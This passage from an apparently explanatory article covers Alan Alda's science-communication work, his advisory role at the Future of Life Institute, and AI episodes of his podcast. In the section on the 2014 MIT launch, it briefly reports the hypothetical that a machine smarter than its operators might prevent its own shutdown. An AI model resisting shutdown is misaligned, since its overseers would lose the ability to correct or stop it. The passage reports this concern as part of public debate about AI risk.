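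Audience ratings also have weaknesses. The undergraduates disagreed widely, even about the best and worst speakers, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. They rated their impression of the speaker, and nobody tested what they had understood. Capers and colleagues found that the simpler a trainee's language was, the less relevant the audience thought the subject, so a scientist could become easier to understand without getting better ratings.

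### The trainers' reply

The Connecticut researchers ran the training themselves, and they don't conclude that it is useless to train scientists. In UConn Today's *Testing the Success of Their Communication Class, Scientists are Surprised*, Rubega says the students clearly learned what good communication requires, but that knowing this is different from doing it. "Nobody masters a complex skill in six months," Capers adds. Each trainee had at most two chances during the course to plan a piece of communication, deliver it and review it. Capers and colleagues compare this to trying to improve a tennis backhand by reading about it.

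The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers didn't follow the trainees after the course, and they know of no rigorous study of how much practice is enough. Wyss, Rubega and Capers (2021) argue that without rigorous assessment, trainers can't tell whether they are wasting their time.

If the trainers are right about practice, short workshops alone are unlikely to produce skilled communicators. Most of an improvisation workshop is practice, though, so its length alone doesn't show how it would compare with the Connecticut course. According to Cole, Alda doubted that his one afternoon in California would have a lasting effect, which was why he wanted a university to teach scientists regularly. After one of the centre's workshops, most participants have to keep practising on their own.

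## The podcast, the Future of Life Institute and Alda's words on AI

While the centre at Stony Brook was teaching scientists to communicate with the public, Alda played a smaller role in the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wanted scientists and the public to discuss dangers. Its founders are the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Tufts University.

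### The launch at MIT

FLI opened on the evening of Saturday 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", which Alda moderated in a lecture hall at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists five speakers and their subjects. The geneticist George Church spoke about synthetic biology, and Ting Wu, also a geneticist, spoke about personal genetics. Andrew McAfee, who studies digital business, discussed the wealth and inequality that new machines may bring. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, spoke about the near future of AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn spoke about AI in the long term.

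In 2014, FLI was not yet mainly about AI. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a report from a sister organisation at Cambridge University in England, gives FLI's mission as supporting work on "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", and AI doesn't appear in it. The emphasis soon shifted. According to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, Elon Musk gave $10 million, and FLI's first round of grants, in 2015, went mainly to AI safety research. FLI now describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff. Alda joined in 2014, when its mission was broader, so his joining doesn't show that he held any particular view of AI.

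### What Alda asked

Alda asked the panel whether people could switch off a machine that was smarter than they were. This is harder than it sounds, because being switched off would make a machine fail at almost any goal. The machine therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, and if it can plan better than its operators, it may find a way.

He also asked whether people whose jobs depended on AI would agree to switch it off, a problem that would remain even if engineers solved the first one. A hospital, bank or army that has handed its work to AI can't switch it off without stopping that work, and the people best placed to notice a fault may also have the most to lose by reporting it.

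Alda brought up weapons that select and kill people on their own, which were part of Wilczek's subject. They have since become the focus of one of FLI's main campaigns. In September 2026, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiations that November on a binding autonomous weapons treaty.

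Alda also asked how scientists could warn of a danger without the public dismissing them as Luddites (a term from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s), and whether scientists could be trusted to police themselves. CSER likewise reports that the panel discussed how scientists can argue for safe technological progress. Alda's two questions are hard to resolve together because scientists outside a field are easy to dismiss as not understanding it, while those inside it have careers that depend on its going ahead.

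Not all of these remarks express Alda's own opinions. A moderator asks the questions an audience needs answered, and on *Scientific American Frontiers* Alda had made a habit of saying his guesses aloud so that a scientist could correct them. He could ask whether a machine would let itself be switched off without believing that it wouldn't. But he was speaking for himself when he argued that the public must understand enough about these technologies to ask good questions, as he had argued about science in general for years.

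### The advisory role

Alda was already involved before the launch. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford University, invited people to the coming event and called Alda, Tallinn, Church and Wilczek "board members", though their roles differed. Tallinn was a founder, while Alda, Church and Wilczek belonged to the scientific advisory board, whose scientists and public figures agreed to advise FLI but do not run it. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists the five founders as the board of directors.

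In March 2022, Wikipedia listed 14 members of the scientific advisory board. Among them were the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, the astronomers Saul Perlmutter and Sandra Faber, Musk, and one other actor, Morgan Freeman. Stephen Hawking was a member until his death in 2018.

There is good evidence that Alda was an adviser from 2014 to 2022 but little from after that, so it is less clear whether he still is one. FLI's biography of him gives no role at the institute and no dates. It also looks old, since it describes the Flame Challenge, last held in 2018, as a yearly competition. The Org, a website that publishes organisation charts, still listed him as "Scientific Advisor" in September 2025, but its entry repeats FLI's biography word for word and was probably copied from it.

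Alda's work in science communication very likely led to the invitation. Aguirre named communicators among the advisers at the launch, and most of FLI's biography of Alda is about the television programmes, the Alda Center, the Flame Challenge and the World Science Festival. On the first night, FLI had him draw out five experts in front of a general audience, which was close to what he had done on *Frontiers*. His fame presumably helped too, since a well-liked actor could clearly be useful to a new organisation with an alarming message, and the biography opens with the year in which he had Oscar, Tony and Emmy nominations and a bestselling book. But FLI could have found a more famous actor with no interest in science. Wikipedia describes both Alda and Freeman as science communicators.

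FLI is best known to the public for its open letters, especially the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It is unclear whether Alda has signed any of them. His place on the advisory board doesn't show that he has, because advisers can decline to sign.

### Clear+Vivid

Since the launch, Alda has talked about AI mostly on *Clear+Vivid*, the interview podcast about communication that he started in 2018. Graham Chedd, his producer on *Frontiers*, is its executive producer. By mid-May 2026 the podcast had reached its thirty-third season and 417 episodes, or roughly 280 hours, according to Play Podcasts' *Clear+Vivid with Alan Alda*. Episodes come out weekly and typically last about 40 minutes, which gives guests much longer to explain an idea than the scientists on *Frontiers* had.

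The show is advertised as a way to "connect better with others", and many of its subjects come straight from the training at Stony Brook. In the spring of 2026, Alda spoke to the psychologist Julia Minson about how to disagree without souring a conversation, and to the medical correspondent Jon LaPook, whose short films train health workers to be more humane. Other guests have their own ways of reaching the public. The climate scientist Kate Marvel built each chapter of a book around an emotion her research stirs in her, and Morgan McSweeney explains medicine on TikTok under the name Dr. Noc.

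AI is a small part of *Clear+Vivid with Alan Alda*. Podfriend lists 49 releases between 1 July 2025 and 2 June 2026, five of which are season trailers. Only three of the other 44 appear from their descriptions to be substantially about AI.

### Chatbots and M\*A\*S\*H

Early in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alda asked the program to write a new scene for Hawkeye and his M\*A\*S\*H tentmate, B.J. Hunnicutt. He then performed it on the podcast with Mike Farrell, who had played B.J. It was the first time in four decades that they had played the characters together, according to Military.com (2023).

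Alda chose the premise, in which Hawkeye's underwear has gone missing and he suspects B.J. In the scene, Hawkeye says he wears these shorts whenever he has important surgery, but insists he isn't superstitious. B.J. reminds him of the week he wore the same pair of socks because he had won at poker in them, and of the time he made everyone in the operating room walk backwards to ward off bad luck. Hawkeye replies that the shorts inspire him and remind him of his grandmother. He then defends "the sanctity of undergarments", and B.J. promises not to search anyone's underwear drawer without a warrant.

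The scene has a good comic situation, in which a man denies being superstitious while his friend lists the evidence, but most of the lines are flat. According to Military.com, ChatGPT knew what a joke was but hadn't learned to make up a good one, and even two actors who knew the parts couldn't save the scene. Readers of *Alan Alda and Mike Farrell Perform New M\*A\*S\*H Scene*, on a fan site, were kinder. One thought it no worse than what the show's own writers might have produced in the last three seasons.

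The scene was a lenient test of the program. Alda had to guide it with prompts, and he cut and rearranged its output, so listeners heard his edited version. The scene also tested only one early chatbot, so it does not show what current models can write.

Alda kept experimenting with chatbots. The show's note on Podbean for his conversation with the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes Alda as "a little obsessed" with them and well aware that they can be seriously, "even dangerously", stupid. This is about as direct a statement of Alda's own view as the show's notes offer. At MIT in 2014 he had asked about machines too clever to control, whereas the danger here is that people rely on a machine that gets things wrong. Kelly's remedy in the episode is "AI whisperers", people with a talent for coaxing chatbots into being useful.

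### The guests' warnings and Alda's

The other AI episodes mainly show what the guests think. In 2024 Alda interviewed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to Clear+Vivid's note on the episode *Eric Schmidt*, he was alarmed by AI's many dangers, especially its ability to create fake people in an election year, and enthusiastic about what it could do for medicine, education and climate change. Alda's guests that year also included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the psychologist Paul Bloom, whose episode is about whether AI can be moral.

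Kate Crawford, who has spent twenty years studying the technical, social and environmental effects of AI, was more doubtful about the benefits. According to LanguaTalk's *Kate Crawford*, she argues for much more scepticism about where AI is useful and more concern about where it does harm. In December 2025 the computer scientist Alex Pentland drew on history and bees for ways to manage information overload on social media, which AI is increasing.

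The guests Alda chose show some range, since Schmidt and Li helped to build the industry that Crawford criticises. Alda didn't endorse Crawford's criticism or Schmidt's hopes for medicine just by broadcasting them.

Alda took a more active part in "If Robots Had a Podcast", released on 8 July 2025. He let AI bots run most of the show to see how much they could do while remaining under human control. According to Podfriend, it seems to go well for a while, "but then dangers start to emerge" and "it gets a little scary". The episode dramatizes the question about control that Alda had put to the panel eleven years earlier. The people making the show decided what the bots would do and which parts to broadcast, so it is a piece of radio rather than an experiment. The opening also mixes many voices, so a warning heard there isn't necessarily Alda's. He contributed the set-up, in which listeners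 follow the bots for themselves.

The most recent of these episodes, from 24 March 2026, is titled "Is AI mostly hype?" The guest is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has spent more than twenty years attacking exaggerated claims about AI and now criticizes the large language models behind today's chatbots. He is even more concerned about what may come after them. When Alda and Chedd introduced the season two weeks earlier, they described the subject more mildly, as why chatbots "can still be exasperating".
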